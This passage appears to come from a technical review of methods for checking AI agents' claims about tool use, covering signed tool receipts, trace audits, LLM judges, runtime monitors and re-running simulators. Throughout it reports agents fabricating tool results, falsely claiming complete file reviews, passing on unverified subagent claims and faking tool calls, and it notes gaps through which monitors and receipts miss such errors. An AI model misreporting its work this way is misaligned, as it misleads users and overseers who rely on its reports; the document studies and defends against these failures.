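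Some systems use templates but let the model choose what goes into them. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, tested one such system on reports of statistical results. Across repeated runs on the same results, the numbers in the reports overlapped by only 61.1%, because the model selected different findings each time.

The choice of which figures to report can change the meaning. In one brain-imaging study, 10,041 connections between brain regions differed between obese and normal-weight participants, but only 8 still did after the analysis accounted for body mass index. A report that gave only the first number would be accurate but very misleading.

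Fan and colleagues propose that software choose the findings, insert the numbers, and limit how strongly the model may word each claim, leaving the model to write only the connecting prose. Compared with the hybrid, this raised the overlap by 37.4 percentage points for brain-imaging reports and by 20.5 for clinical trials. The overlap measures consistency, not correctness, so reports that all left out the same important finding would still score well. For the solar plant, fixed selection would prevent the model from dropping the field that says nobody studied stability.

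The case for model-written text is that it reads better and can answer questions nobody anticipated. There is little evidence that fluent wording helps people. Participants in the planning experiment by Fouilhé and colleagues rated it as more helpful but didn't clearly plan better. An engineer who only needs to know why a plant failed would lose little by reading a template instead.

Answering follow-up questions is more useful. A developer may want to know what an outage test is, whether a smaller plant would pass, or why the limit is 110%. The model doesn't have to write every answer. It could turn the question about a smaller plant into a tool call, and a template could report the result. The model would write its own text only for questions such as what an outage test is, with any simulated values inserted by reference. This keeps most of the benefit of conversation, though someone still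 has to write and maintain the templates.

### Which of the six sentences each design would catch

The table is based on three assumptions: PCN applies the exact rule to a stored loading of 118, SymGen has an extra rule that rejects any digits the model types itself, and the templates are correct.

| Sentence | PCN | SymGen with no typed digits | Fixed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct account | passes | passes | prints it |
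| 2. 112% instead of 118% | flagged, or bare if untagged | can't occur | can't occur |
| 3. Wrong line | passes | passes | can't occur |
| 4. Unsupported cause | passes | passes | can't occur |
| 5. "A 40 MW plant would be approved" | "40" is bare or flagged | rejected | can't occur |
| 6. "No stability problem was found" | passes | passes | prints "stability not studied" |

PCN has to handle the digits in names such as "bus 14" and "line 12–14" separately. A simple scanner would treat the 14 as a bare number, but a name can't match a claim's value, which is a quantity. SymGen can insert names as easily as quantities, but it doesn't check that the model has picked the right one. In sentence 3, the model would have used the field for the outage instead of the field for the overloaded line.

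Sentences 4 and 6 pass under PCN because they contain no measured value to check. Solatorio warns that users may mistake the verification marks for a guarantee of the whole answer. That risk is greatest when an unsupported causal claim follows several verified figures.

PCN and SymGen catch sentence 5 only because the report does not contain the number 40. If the agent had run the study at 40 MW and the plant had failed, 40 would be in the record. The model could then tag the number correctly, or insert it by reference, and still write that the plant would be approved. To catch that error, the software would have to compare the word "approved" with the decision field.

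## Signed receipts: proving that a tool call took place

Proof-Carrying Numbers compares a figure with a stored value but does not check whether that value came from a real tool call. An agent can also report a call it never made, for example by writing "I ran the stability study" when it never requested one. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes NabaOS, a system that keeps a signed record, or receipt, of every tool call.

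The agent's runtime, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, writes the receipts. When the model requests a tool, the runtime executes the call, stores a receipt, and gives the model the output with the receipt's identifier. The prompt instructs the model to tag each factual claim in its answer with its source type and supporting receipt. A checker then compares the claims with the receipts and shows the user a trust level, from "fully verified" to "ungrounded".

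### Hashes and keyed signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and a small change, such as from 118 to 112, gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can find two sets of data with the same hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so someone who alters a record can also replace its hash.

A keyed signature prevents this by including a secret key in the calculation. NabaOS uses the method that *HMAC* (Krawczyk, 1997) describes for parties who share such a key. The runtime holds the key, and the model has no access to it. A model can generate a string that looks like a signature, but the string won't match the runtime's result when the runtime repeats the calculation.

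The table shows what a receipt for the rejected solar plant might contain, and which fields enter the signature according to Basu's printed formula.

| Field | Constructed example | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | r17 | yes |
| Tool name | connection study | yes |
| Input hash | fingerprint of the request | yes |
| Output hash | fingerprint of the full report | yes |
| Time of the call | 10:42:07 | yes |
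| Duration | 8 seconds | no |
| Result count | 1 violation | no |
| Extracted facts | line 12–14, 118%, limit 110% | no |

According to Basu's text, changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the formula leaves the count out. Someone who can edit the stored receipts but doesn't know the key could change the count from 1 to 0, or the loading from 118% to 108%, and the signature would still be valid. The checker compares these same fields, the count and the facts, with the prose.

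If the runtime has kept the full output, the checker can detect this by confirming that the output matches the signed hash and extracting the count and facts again. Basu's protocol doesn't include that step, and adding the count and facts to the signature would be simpler. ZeroClaw Labs' *Tool Receipts* documents an implementation, based on Basu's paper, that signs the tool name, the arguments, the full result and the time, but it describes no step that compares the wording of the reply with the result.

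The input hash makes it hard to see whether the run matched the question. To find out whether the study used an upper voltage limit of 1.05 or 1.10, an engineer would have to hash both versions of the request and see which one matches. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) keeps the arguments themselves in each receipt, so the engineer could read them.

### A different check for each type of claim

Basu takes the claim types from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies knowledge by its source. For a claim of direct output, such as "line 12–14 reaches 118%", the checker looks up the receipt, verifies the signature, and compares the claim with the receipt's count and facts. If the claim cites a website, the checker confirms that the agent fetched it. It flags claims with no evidence as unverifiable.

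For an inference, the checker tests only that the premises exist. Basu's example is "Alice seems stressed", which passes if the tool output contains emails from Alice. By the same rule, "line 12–14 is overloaded, so every other line must be close to its limit" would pass, because the overload is in the receipt. Basu states that the system doesn't check reasoning. The inference label still shows the reader that the agent drew the conclusion itself, which a plain "verified" mark would hide.

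A claim of absence passes if the cited call returned zero results. The agent never ran a stability study, so it has no stability receipt to cite for "no stability problem was found". The checker will flag that sentence if the model cites nothing or invents an identifier.

The model could instead cite the study it did run. For the rejected plant, that study's receipt records one violation, so the stability claim fails, though for the wrong reason. If the plant had passed the power flow and the outage test, the receipt would show zero violations and the claim would pass. To prevent this, a developer would have to specify which studies can support which claims of absence.

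A count of zero can also mean that the run failed. A stability simulation that crashes after two seconds may list no problems. Basu's receipt has no field for whether the call succeeded. Maxwell's receipts record separately whether the tool ran and whether it succeeded, and a failed call can't support a claim that the work was done.

All this relies on the model tagging its claims correctly. Basu reports that about 92% of Claude's responses included the tags, compared with 88% for GPT-4 and 85% for open-weight models. The checker treats a response without tags as entirely ungrounded. It can still detect some wrong counts without tags, but it can't reliably distinguish inferences from direct observations.

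### Detection of inserted errors

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated agent responses in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct. Basu made the other 1,200 by systematically inserting errors into correct responses, with 200 responses for each of six error types.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Fabricated tool call | 94.2% |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% |
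| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
| Source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The check raised false alarms on 4% of the correct responses and added about 12 milliseconds. The best alternative Basu tested, a small classifier trained on features of the responses, detected 68% of the errors with a 10% false-alarm rate.

The exact figures deserve some caution. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the mean of the rates above is 87% across six equal groups. The individual rates also don't correspond to whole numbers of responses. For example, 94.2% of 200 is 188.4. Averaging over repeated runs could explain the fractions, but the paper doesn't mention any such runs.

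It is also unclear why NabaOS missed any fabricated calls. Each one contained an identifier with no matching receipt, so a lookup should have found all 200. Basu describes this check as deterministic and gives no reason for the misses. Perhaps the software sometimes failed to extract the identifier from the response, in which case better signatures wouldn't help.

The benchmark doesn't test the signatures, because none of the six errors involves tampering with a stored receipt. An unsigned log that the model can't edit would support the same checks.

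### Errors that models make on their own

Inserted errors are probably easier to detect than natural ones. A model that fabricates a result may cite no call, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it gave Grid-Mind's user the figure of 127 MW, or it may cite a genuine receipt from a different run. Neither case involves an invalid identifier that a lookup could catch, so the checker has to work out from the wording what the sentence claims.

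In Maxwell's system, Epistemic Guard, a small language model looks for sentences that claim a completed action, and the software matches them with signed receipts. The system classified 93.2% of responses correctly on a benchmark of 250. Its accuracy dropped to 76.7% when Maxwell tested it on 60 live responses from two open-weight models whose tools sometimes failed. It flagged 25 of the 26 unsupported responses, but also 13 of the 34 sound ones.

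Seven of those false alarms were accurate reports of the form "attempted X, but failed". The software could therefore flag an agent that correctly reports that its power flow did not converge. The other six involved tool names that the software didn't recognise, a problem developers of specialised simulators can expect unless they register their own tools.

*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) studied a different fault, in which the model does issue a call but the call is invalid. Ten models produced 322 such calls when given prompts designed to provoke them. The models requested nonexistent tools 34 times when they wrote calls as unconstrained JSON, and 3 times when the interface enforced a schema. The runtime can reject these requests by checking its list of tools, so it doesn't need receipts for them. But the gap between the two interfaces shows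 how much natural errors depend on how developers connect the model, which inserted errors can't reveal.

### The case for stronger proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify a statement about a computation without repeating it or seeing the private data behind it. Researchers have built such proofs for language models, so a provider can prove which model produced an answer. Basu prefers receipts because these proofs take minutes per query and typically need specialised hardware. Another reason is that the proofs show only that the model ran correctly, so they don't rule out a false statement.

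The third reason is a good one when the model misreports a result. If the model reads 118% and writes 112%, a valid proof will confirm that it wrote 112%. But *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) addresses a dishonest provider, which could substitute another model or make up the tool results. A receipt signed by that provider would not protect against either. The proofs in *zkAgent* cover the tool results as well as the model's computation, so Basu's summary of what such proofs show is too narrow.

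The time needed to generate a proof is still a problem in conversation. Wang and colleagues needed 99.74 seconds to prove one session of a coding assistant, although verifying the proof took 0.28 seconds. The proving time would matter little in a grid-connection study that already takes years. Model size may be the harder limit, since *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes these proofs as more suitable for local tools and small models than for models with billions of parameters.

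*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) answers Basu's third objection more directly. Its proofs cover statements about the data, such as whether a value exceeds a limit. A compromised agent can still write false prose, but it can't attach a valid proof of a false statement. A grid company could use such a proof to show that a line exceeds its limit without disclosing the loading.

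For many simulations, a simpler option is to run them again. A reviewer who has the grid model and the arguments can repeat the study without trusting a receipt or a proof.

### Who holds the key

According to the NabaOS documentation, users host the runtime themselves, so the key would normally be on the user's own machine. The receipts then protect the user from the model's mistakes, which is Basu's main aim, but they don't protect anyone else from the person who controls the runtime. A solar developer could sign a receipt for a study that never took place and send it to the grid company, or delete the receipt for a study that the project failed. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) criticises Basu's design on these grounds.

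HMAC adds to the problem because the same key creates and checks a signature, so a grid company that could verify the developer's receipts could also forge them. ZeroClaw Labs acknowledges that third parties can't verify its receipts. Its software also generates a new key every time it restarts, after which nobody can check the old receipts.

Public-key signatures solve this part of the problem. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Maxwell and IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) both use such signatures. The latter is a draft format for receipts that outsiders can check offline. But a compromised runtime can sign a false record with a valid key.

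Even if the runtime is honest, an agent with a tool that reads files on the same machine may be able to read the key file. Maxwell therefore keeps the key in a separate process and recommends a separate user account when the machine runs untrusted code.

Figuera proposes that the service receiving the call should sign the receipt. For the solar plant, the simulator vendor's server would sign a record of what it received and returned, and publish an encrypted copy in a public log. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, a draft by xkumakichi (2026), also allows the caller to sign the same record. These designs add little if the simulator runs on the developer's own computer, because the developer then controls both the caller and the service.

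Figuera acknowledges that a service could collude with the operator and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. A call that never happened leaves no receipt, regardless of who signs. And if the vendor's grid model contains the wrong capacity for line 12–14, the server will sign the wrong loading.

Commercial signing is at an early stage. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning blocks so that its servers can recognise them later. The signature shows that Claude generated the text, but not that a simulator ran.

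### The six sentences with a valid receipt

All six sentences about the solar plant follow a study that did take place, so the model could attach the same valid receipt to each of them, and checking the signature alone would catch none of the errors. The table shows what NabaOS's comparison would add if the stored facts included every field of the report and the model tagged its claims honestly.

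| Sentence | Tag | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct account | direct output | verified |
| 2. 112% instead of 118% | direct output | flagged |
| 3. Wrong line | direct output | flagged only if the checker compares field by field |
| 4. Unsupported cause | inference | passes, labelled as an inference |
| 5. "A 40 MW plant would be approved" | inference | passes, labelled as an inference |
| 6. "No stability problem was found" | absence | flagged |

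Basu doesn't explain how the checker matches the words of a claim to particular facts. If it looks for each value separately, it will accept sentence 3.

In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) bind each receipt to the exact wording of a claim and the passage it cites, so nobody can move a valid receipt to another sentence unnoticed. Their checker rejected all 144 records they had damaged or altered, but it accepted all 16 claims they had written to exploit its basic test of support, which requires at least half of a claim's distinct words to appear in the source.

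Sentence 3 would pass that test too. The test ignores single characters, and 8 of the sentence's 14 remaining distinct words and numbers appear in the report. Hu and colleagues therefore report the integrity of the record and the support for the claim as separate results. They also tested a stricter support check that looks for contradictions. On 384 pairs of claims and sources, this check still wrongly accepted about 7% of the unsupported claims.

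## An audit of 33,583 agent traces: measuring failures of grounding

A receipt can show that a tool call took place, but not how often agents make false claims about their calls. Researchers measure this with traces, which are logs of an agent's messages, tool calls, arguments and results. The audit of 33,583 traces by Bhaskar Gurram, an independent researcher, is unusually thorough, but the 13 models it covers are old, so tests of current models give a better idea of how often agents make such claims now.

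### False claims by current models

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. Software recorded which files' contents reached the model. A file counted as read if a tool result showed a single line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the agent's final response either described the review as complete or didn't mention the unread files.

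The table shows four of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Read every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read every file. Agents that admitted that their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew about the gap.

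These rates probably don't apply to all agent work. The test has only five scenarios, and Smyth and colleagues made them demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mainly on Claude Opus models, which may bias the comparison between companies.

The same fault could easily occur with simulators. An engineer might ask an agent to test every single outage on a grid, and the agent might test most of them but report that the grid passes. Checking the numbers in that report wouldn't catch the error, because none of them is wrong, but software could catch it by counting the runs.

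The companies' own reports are less specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents (helper agents it delegates work to) without verifying them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't measure how often the model makes false claims about tools.

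*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, covers prompts that call for a capability the model lacks. On these prompts, Mythos Preview avoided making things up in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out a fake tool call and a fake result.

Current models seem better at copying figures than at describing their own work. The financial agents that Zhu and colleagues tested rarely got digits or arithmetic wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from result files but also made three unsupported claims about how the experiment worked. It presented the claims as confidently as the tables. This is a single anecdote, but it shows why accurate numbers are a poor reason to trust the text around them.

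### Tools whose results can be recomputed

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) wanted to score agents without relying on anyone's opinion of their answers. Gurram first published the study in April 2026 and later replaced its main measurements. The agents used simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping.

Most of these tools are deterministic. The weather tool, for instance, invents a temperature from the call's arguments, so the same call always returns the same value. Gurram could therefore compute what the right call would have returned, even if the agent never made it. To check this, Gurram repeated 10,396 logged calls, and every result matched the log except for the dates in forecasts. The calendar was an exception because several sessions shared it, so for calendar tasks the correct result is the one the agent received from a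 call with the right arguments.

The benchmark came with a reference text for most tasks, but these texts, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", describe the task instead of answering it. The benchmark also came with a list of the correct calls for each task, but in 360 of 945 checkable tasks (38%) the list contradicted the question. The program that generated the tasks had often drawn one product number or date for the question and a different one for the list.

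Gurram discarded the lists and wrote parsers to extract the required calls from the questions. With the stored lists, the agents' overall accuracy would have been 27.5% instead of 46.8%. Gurram also varied 20 smaller scoring rules one at a time, and none moved the result by more than 2.7 percentage points or changed the ranking of the models.

### Four checks and one outcome code

Gurram's validator is an ordinary program that makes four checks on each trace. The failures in the table are constructed examples.

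| Check | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Every call the question needs was made, in the right order where order matters | The agent books a meeting without checking that the slot is free |
| Parameters | The arguments that actually ran match the question | The question is about London, but the call was for Manchester |
| State | The agent made exactly the changes the task requires | The agent books two appointments instead of one |
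| Answer | The required values are present, and every value comes from the right result, the question or simple arithmetic | The tool returned 24°C, and the agent writes 19°C |

A trace is correct if it passes all four checks, or all but the state check when the task changes nothing. An agent that guesses the right temperature without calling the weather tool fails the first check.

The validator checks each incorrect trace against a fixed sequence of outcome codes and assigns the first that fits. The first code is "fabricated", which means the answer reports a result although no call ran, or claims a change that never succeeded. The validator then checks for malformed calls, refusals, missing calls, wrong parameters, wrong state and wrong values in the answer, in that order.

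The codes therefore understate how often agents misreport values. If an agent asks about the wrong city and then misquotes the temperature, the only code is "wrong parameters". A developer who saw few "wrong values" codes might conclude that the agents quote their tools accurately, when most of the misquotes were counted under earlier codes.

The answer check also recognises only certain kinds of value, such as temperatures, prices, dates and drug names. It tests whether each value appears in the right result for the task, but not whether the sentence attributes the value to the right item.

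Gurram could apply all the checks only to the 20,910 traces that still have a full log. For the rest, including all runs of open-weight models, Gurram had only the final answer and could apply only the fourth check.

### Three scores for the same traces

Gurram compared the validator with two methods from the earlier version of the study. One is a text match, which accepts an answer if it contains the reference text's opening or one of its first few longer words. Given the reference "Weather analysis for Mumbai", it would accept "The weather in Mumbai is 31°C" whatever the tool returned. The other is a majority vote of three LLM judges, which compare the answer with the reference.

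| Model | Text match | LLM judges | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 48.6% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2% | 34.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.2% | 43.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60.8% | 20.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.3% | 30.4% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.6% | 28.1% | 32.7% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 63.4% | 29.4% | 5.6% |

Each score covers 306 traces, except o3-mini's, which covers 35. Gemini-2.0-Flash has an average text-match score, although it ran no tool in 94% of these traces. In about half of them, it reported a result anyway.

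People made similar mistakes when they had the same references. Three annotators labelled 100 traces as right or wrong and agreed closely with each other. The validator could score 85 of these traces and disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18. The recomputed results supported the validator in 16 of those cases and the annotators in none, while the other two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent described a plausible result without running any tool. In four, the annotators marked the agent wrong when it had correctly refused to do something impossible, such as cancel an event that didn't exist.

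This is good evidence that annotators can agree on incorrect labels. It is weaker evidence that the validator is correct, because the validator relies on the same recomputed results that settled the disagreements. If a parser had misread a question, that review might have repeated the mistake. Gurram also developed the parsers while looking at some of the same data.

### What an LLM judge needs to see

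The LLM judges' agreement with the annotators depended heavily on the prompt's wording. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, 17 combinations of judge and prompt scored between 0.21 and 0.72. Neither the judges nor the annotators could see the right answer, so a high score means only that a judge made the same decisions as the annotators.

Judges do better with precise questions and the relevant evidence. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents that handle calls about electricity bills. For each check, they gave a language model the expected value, the permitted tolerance and the part of the conversation to examine. They also wrote a conventional program to do the same checks. Across 744 checks, GPT-5.6-terra agreed with the program 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna 98.9%.

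When Meyer and colleagues reviewed the disagreements from both comparisons, the language model was right in 7 cases and the program in 8. All of the program's errors came from interpreting speech, where its rules could confuse a postal code with a quantity. The language models missed evidence or gave verdicts that contradicted their own reasoning. Using both kinds of checker together could therefore be useful, but the 99.1% agreement rate does not account for errors that both made.

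In the same study, a simulated caller, also a language model, judged that its requests had been met in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of these (54.2%) failed the check against the record. The caller had only the agent's words to judge by, and an agent might say "your payment is recorded" when no tool had recorded the right amount.

Few studies of agents' reports have tested their judges this closely. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the evidence that research agents write unreliable reports comes almost entirely from expert review or a single LLM judge. They knew of no study that had checked such verdicts claim by claim against labels from people who hadn't seen the verdicts.

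### One wrong argument in the first call

To measure how an early mistake affects the final answer, Gurram ran the same task twice with the same model. In one run, software changed an argument of the first tool call after the model had written it. The new value was valid but wrong, such as Manchester instead of London, a different patient's number, or a date shifted by 180 days. The agent received the result of the altered call and carried on.

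Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% in the normal runs to 74.5% in the altered runs. Only the altered run was wrong in 286 pairs, and only the normal run was wrong in 47. The difference of 239 pairs is 22.0% of the total (95% confidence interval: 18.4 to 25.5 percentage points).

The effect was larger when the altered call ran without trouble. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none was malformed, the error rate rose by 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. Gurram treats this increase as descriptive, because what happened in the altered runs determined which pairs were included.

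Agents rarely recovered. Of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, 157 received the code "wrong parameters", meaning the agent never repeated the call with the correct value. In 135 of those, the answer also contained values that the right result didn't support, or left out required ones. Only 9 of the 286 received the code "wrong values", so someone reading only the codes would miss nearly all of this misreporting.

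The experiment may even understate the problem. The model had originally asked for London, so a result for Manchester did not match its request. An agent that chose Manchester by mistake would have no such mismatch to notice.

The LLM judges detected very little of this effect, only 2.5 points on the same pairs, partly because they marked about two-thirds of the answers wrong in both conditions. Under the text match, answers scored 3.2 points higher with the wrong argument. Text matching can miss the error because an answer about Manchester can still contain the word "weather".

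Two models appeared unaffected because they often made no valid tool call. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually no call to alter. GPT-4o-mini often made no call or a malformed one. A test that only measures whether wrong inputs change the answer will give a good score to a model that ignores its tools.

A wrong bus number in a grid study is the same kind of error, and a schema can't catch it. Gurram suggests comparing the executed arguments with the names in the question, which would flag a study of bus 41 when the question was about bus 14. The check separated the altered traces from the normal ones, but partly because of how Gurram constructed the errors.

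### Why agents report results they never obtained

Gurram measured fabricated tool use in all 13 models with a rule that counts a trace if no tool returned anything but the answer still states a result or claims an action. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are lower bounds, since the rule missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge flagged.

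Much of the cause lies in the harness, the software that runs the agent. Gurram's harness uses plain text instead of built-in function calling. The model writes a line beginning with "Action" to request a tool and a line beginning with "Final Answer" to finish. Nothing makes the model stop after an "Action" line, and if it writes both lines at once, the harness accepts the answer and never runs the action.

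In 462 of the 469 traces in which a proprietary model made no tool call during the wrong-argument test, the model wrote a request for the data and then guessed the result before the request was run. When Qwen2.5-14B used its built-in function calling instead, the share of traces with a tool call rose from 61% to 93.5%. A developer could prevent most of these fabrications by stopping the model after each action, or by rejecting any answer that follows an action that was never run. The 127 MW answer from Grid-Mind's development shows the same symptom but may have had a different cause.

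The harness also didn't tell the models which arguments each tool takes. When Gurram added that information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The fabrication rates therefore help explain how a harness can go wrong, but they don't reliably predict how often the same models would fabricate results in a well-built system.

Agents can also invent a value after a tool call that did run. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash with tools that always returned unusable output. When the tool reported an error, the model never misreported the result under their standard prompt. When the status was "ok" but the value was missing or damaged, it often did. When "[REDACTED]" replaced the value, 45.3% of responses presented a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding it.

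The researchers then told the model to begin each response with a line saying whether it had retrieved a usable value. The overall rate of grounding failures fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. But every item in the benchmark had an unusable result, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction also leads the model to reject usable ones.

For a simulator, it is safer to report the failure in the tool's own output. Voltages from a power flow that didn't converge can look normal, unlike a redacted field, so a model would have little chance of noticing the problem. The software around the solver can check whether the calculation converged and return an error instead of the last values.

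### A monitor that mostly withholds answers

Gurram also tested a monitor that could run in daily use. It withholds the agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. It needs no language model and takes about 7 microseconds per trace.

Withholding answers reduces the number of wrong ones, even if the answers are picked at random. For GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8% according to the text match. Withholding the same number at random would have lowered it to 37.1%. Under the validator, that small advantage disappeared. The monitor withheld 186 answers to checkable questions, and 100 of them were on tasks that the agent had got wrong in a separate run without the monitor. A random selection would have included about 130. Two runs of the same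 task can differ, which may explain part of the shortfall.

The number check was the weaker half. It treated list numbers and parts of dates as unsupported values, so it withheld many good answers. The monitor also missed the altered arguments, because the answer's numbers did appear in a tool result, but for the wrong city. It also missed answers written without any tool call. Grid-Mind's scan is cruder, but it is designed to catch those answers.

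In earlier versions of the study, Gurram claimed that the monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools, but withdrew the claim after finding that the apparent reduction reflected the number of withheld answers.

### Testing claims about plans

An agent that proposes a plan also implicitly claims that every step is possible and that the last one reaches the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) checked such claims step by step. It described 50 tasks in ordinary language, such as moving patients between hospital wards. Ten of the tasks had no solution. Each task had a hidden model in PDDL, a formal language that defines when each action is allowed and what it changes, and a program used this model to check every action.

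In one condition, the model wrote a complete plan before acting. GPT-4o, instructed to think step by step, did best, solving 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (77.5%). In the other condition, an agent acted one step at a time through tools and could inspect the current state at any time. The best result in that condition was 16 of 40.

The second condition should have been at least as easy, because an agent could collect the full description with four calls, write the whole plan and then carry it out. But the agents inspected the state before only 7.3% of their actions. Most failed runs ended with an action that wasn't allowed, though the test was strict in ending a run after one such action.

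Adding a critic didn't help. The critic was a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action using only the information the agent already had. On solvable tasks, 66% of runs ended in a forbidden action with the critic, compared with 67% without it. Like Gurram's LLM judges, the critic lacked the evidence needed to reach a reliable judgment.

The systems recognised that a task had no solution in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). They called a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts. So an agent that said no plan existed was usually right in this test, but the lack of such a statement was very weak evidence that a plan did exist. A planner who needs to know whether a job is possible should have a solver check it, as OptiChat does.

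The four models are older and don't reason at length before answering, and each setup ran once per task. Current models may do considerably better. The method would still be useful for testing them, since it doesn't depend on how convincing the plan sounds.

### Why a live system can't use the same checks

An audit can use a known correct answer because the auditor chooses the questions. Gurram's questions came from 38 checkable templates, so a parser could find the city or date and determine which calls were necessary. Gurram still had to exclude questions with phrases such as "tomorrow", which the parser couldn't resolve.

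In daily use, people phrase questions however they like, and the language model has to turn them into the right call. A program that could do this reliably for every question would make the model unnecessary. A program can do it for a narrow class of questions, as Grid-Mind's forced routing does for questions about capacity.

A live system can still compare an answer with the results the agent received, and it can repeat a call to see whether the simulator returns the same values. Neither check shows whether the agent should have made a different call. If someone asks about the weather in London and the agent correctly quotes the weather in Manchester, the answer will pass a live comparison with the tool output. Gurram's validator would fail the trace because it checks the answer against what the call for London returns.

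An audit also depends on an accurate log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an attack that OpenAI's agents made on the company Hugging Face during a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. If an agent can write to its own log, an auditor needs separate records such as signed receipts.

### The six sentences under the validator

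The table is based on three assumptions: a developer has extended the validator to recognise percentages, megawatts and line names; the report on the solar plant is the right result; and the rest of the agent's answer contains every required value.

| Sentence | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct account | passes | Every value is in the report |
| 2. 112% instead of 118% | fails | 112% is in neither the report nor the question |
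| 3. Wrong line | passes | 118% and line 13–15 are both in the report |
| 4. Unsupported cause | passes | It contains no value to check |
| 5. "A 40 MW plant would be approved" | fails | 40 MW is in neither the report nor the question |
| 6. "No stability problem was found" | passes | It contains no value to check |

The result for sentence 6 depends on what the user asked. If the user asked whether the plant would be stable, the correct trace must include a stability run. The agent made no such run, so it would fail the first check however it worded its answer. Similarly, a question about a 40 MW plant would require a study at 40 MW. Basing the required runs on the user's question is an advantage over the checks that start from the agent's own output.

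## MechSim: testing causal explanations by re-running the simulator

An agent can quote every number in a report correctly and still give a false cause. Suppose schools close on day 30 of a simulated epidemic and infections peak on day 40. An agent might report both dates correctly and write that the closure ended the growth, but infections may have peaked because few people were left to infect. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), which covers language models in social simulation, warns that generated narratives can include causal relationships that the simulation doesn't contain.

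Running the simulated epidemic again with the schools open tests the agent's explanation. If infections still peak on day 40 at the same level, the explanation is wrong. Yang, Li and Rodríguez built this kind of re-run into MechSim, a system released in June 2026 that explains the results of epidemic and supply-chain simulators.

### How MechSim builds an explanation

MechSim first gives a language model the simulator's code or description, with logs and summary statistics from its runs, and asks it for a graph. In an epidemic simulator, the nodes are groups of people, such as the susceptible, exposed, infectious, hospitalised, recovered and dead. Each arrow is labelled with the mechanism that moves people from one group to the next and the assumption behind it. For example, the arrow from susceptible to exposed is labelled with the rate βSI/N, where β is the transmission rate, S and I are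 the numbers of susceptible and infectious people, and N is the population. The assumption is homogeneous mixing, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

MechSim also changes parameters and assumptions, re-runs the simulator, and ranks the changes by their effect. Separately, it retrieves up to five research papers, of which the model sees at most 800 characters of each abstract. The language model then writes an explanation in four parts:

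- an interpretation of the output
- the paths through the graph that lead to it
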